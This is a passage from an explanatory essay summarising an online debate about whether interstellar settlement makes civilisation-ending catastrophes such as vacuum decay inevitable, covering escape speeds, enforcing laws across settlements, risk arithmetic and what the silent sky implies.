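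Finnveden also pointed out that Charles Stross's hostile probes were supposed to kill young civilisations before they became powerful. An advanced civilisation could watch for such machines and destroy them before they had built up their forces. JordanStone has since moved a long way towards this view, and in the 2026 post expects physics to favour defenders and suggests that self-replicating spacecraft might be easy to stop unless they had time to multiply in uninhabited space.

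No defence would work against vacuum decay, so much depends on whether anyone could trigger it. JordanStone had given it a 50 per cent chance of being possible, based on the survey by Stone and colleagues. Finnveden objected that this figure was the chance that our vacuum could decay at all, and that the specialists thought it much less likely that technology could trigger the decay. JordanStone replied that sufficiently advanced technology could bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Finnveden's counterexample was a black hole of 10¹⁰⁰ kilograms, which physics can describe but nobody could build, because the observable universe contains only about 10⁵³ kilograms. *Destroying the universe* estimates a 25 per cent chance that an advanced civilisation could trigger the decay, but describes much of this as guesswork about unknown physics.

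JordanStone's argument therefore depends mainly on catastrophes that nobody can resist, which are also the most speculative. Unlike an earlier warning by Phil Torres, it doesn't depend on settlements being hostile to one another. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* calls Torres's picture of settlements in a Hobbesian state of conflict "largely flawed and unpersuasive". Even if that criticism is right, peaceful settlements could still have accidents.

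### Whether anyone could get away

Another commenter, Jelle Donders, suggested that settlers flying in opposite directions at almost the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no disaster could catch them all. Dan Keys pointed out that speeds don't simply add up in relativity. Two ships that each leave home at 70 per cent of the speed of light move apart at 94 per cent of it, as measured from either ship, and a signal from one can still reach the other. Donders then proposed that the survivors would form a thin shell moving outwards ahead of the destruction.

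Ships that leave a million years before a vacuum bubble starts can stay ahead of it for ever only if their average speed is above 99.994 per cent of the speed of light. The affectable universe shrinks by about one light year per year, so the delay cuts the farthest distance the bubble can ever reach by about a million light years, and the ships must be able to reach farther than the bubble can. At 99 per cent of the speed of light, they would need a head start of about 165 million years.

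*Destroying the universe* models what would happen if settlers spread from galaxy to galaxy and any settled galaxy could trigger a bubble. If the settlers expand fast enough to outrun the bubbles, galaxies near the frontier survive, and the surviving share falls fairly slowly as the number of bubbles increases. If they are even slightly too slow, the share falls exponentially and almost nothing survives. So Donders was right that the destruction might not be total, but only if the settlers have extraordinarily fast ships, and even then those left behind in the older settlements would die.

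### Whether laws could cross the stars

Buck, replying to JordanStone, expected people to find a way to enforce laws across settlements, perhaps by sending AI monitors along with the settlers. The monitors would need the power to intervene on the spot, because a warning sent to even the nearest star would take more than four years to arrive, and the forbidden experiment would be over by then.

On LessWrong, a reader argued that a superintelligent AI would exist before any interstellar civilisation, and would already control whatever people settled. JordanStone answered that the first ship might leave before such an AI existed. Faster ships could probably catch up with the settlers later, but the settlers might refuse to be governed by an AI. This is why JordanStone argued in the 2025 post for a ban on interstellar travel until somebody had worked out a system of government for the galaxy.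 That system would have to meet such demanding requirements that JordanStone compared it to God.

Uniform laws carry their own risk. If the same program ran every settlement, all of them would tend to make the same decisions, so the chance of a catastrophe would be close to either zero or one. A good program would remove the danger that grows with M, but any flaw in it would be present in every settlement. The 2026 post includes a similar concern, that a powerful enforcer might become corrupt or cause the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

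### What the formula leaves out

The formula makes catastrophe look inevitable because it assumes that p is constant and the attempts are independent, and neither has to be true. If the total risk stays at 1 per cent per century, the chance of surviving 1,000 centuries is only about 1 in 23,000. But if the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by a tenth every century, the chance of surviving for ever is about 90 per cent. Ord pointed out that, in general, a civilisation can last indefinitely only if it keeps reducing its risk in this way. That is much harder while it is adding settlements, because the risk from each settlement has to fall faster than the number of settlements grows.

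The attempts are not independent either, because all the settlements share the same physics. MichaelStJules made this point with the two coins. If there is a 30 per cent chance that physics permits an unstoppable catastrophe, the overall chance of one can't exceed 30 per cent, however many settlements there are. So a catastrophe that is "almost inevitable" if it is possible may still be unlikely.

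JordanStone accepted the point but added that a galactic civilisation would need to know whether its coin always lands heads or only 99.9999999 per cent of the time, and that it isn't clear how anyone could find out. By the rule of three, M attempts without a catastrophe show only that p, the chance of catastrophe per attempt, is probably below about 3/M. If p were that high, we should expect three catastrophes in the next M attempts. A good record therefore never guarantees safety for much longer than the period it covers.

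### Opposite lessons from the same sky

Someone who believes that there were many neighbours can take the silence as evidence that the damage from dangerous technologies doesn't spread, since other civilisations would have tried them many times. This evidence isn't available to someone who believes that we are the first, because nobody would have tried them yet.

In the earlier example, the silence left the probability that q = 0.01 at about 1 in 23,000 for someone sure of 1,000 neighbours, one third for someone who gave even odds to 1,000 or none, and one half for someone sure there were none. All three see the same empty sky and treat our survival as an ordinary trial. If people then founded 1,000 independent settlements, each as likely as a separate civilisation to start a spreading catastrophe, a q of 0.01 would make at least one catastrophe almost certain. The three should therefore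 expect a catastrophe with the same probabilities they give to q = 0.01.

Someone who thinks we are first has more reason to be cautious and also loses less by it. By Ord's figures, if we waited a million years before leaving, we would lose only about 0.02 per cent of the galaxies we could otherwise reach. Waiting would be worthwhile if it improved our chances of success by even that much.

That calculation assumes nobody else is competing for those galaxies. JordanStone concedes in the 2026 post that if there are aliens, a civilisation that stays small may have no say in how others manage these dangers, which is a reason to expand quickly. Some people who expect aliens may therefore accept the silence as evidence of a good safety record so far and still want to expand before a less careful civilisation does.
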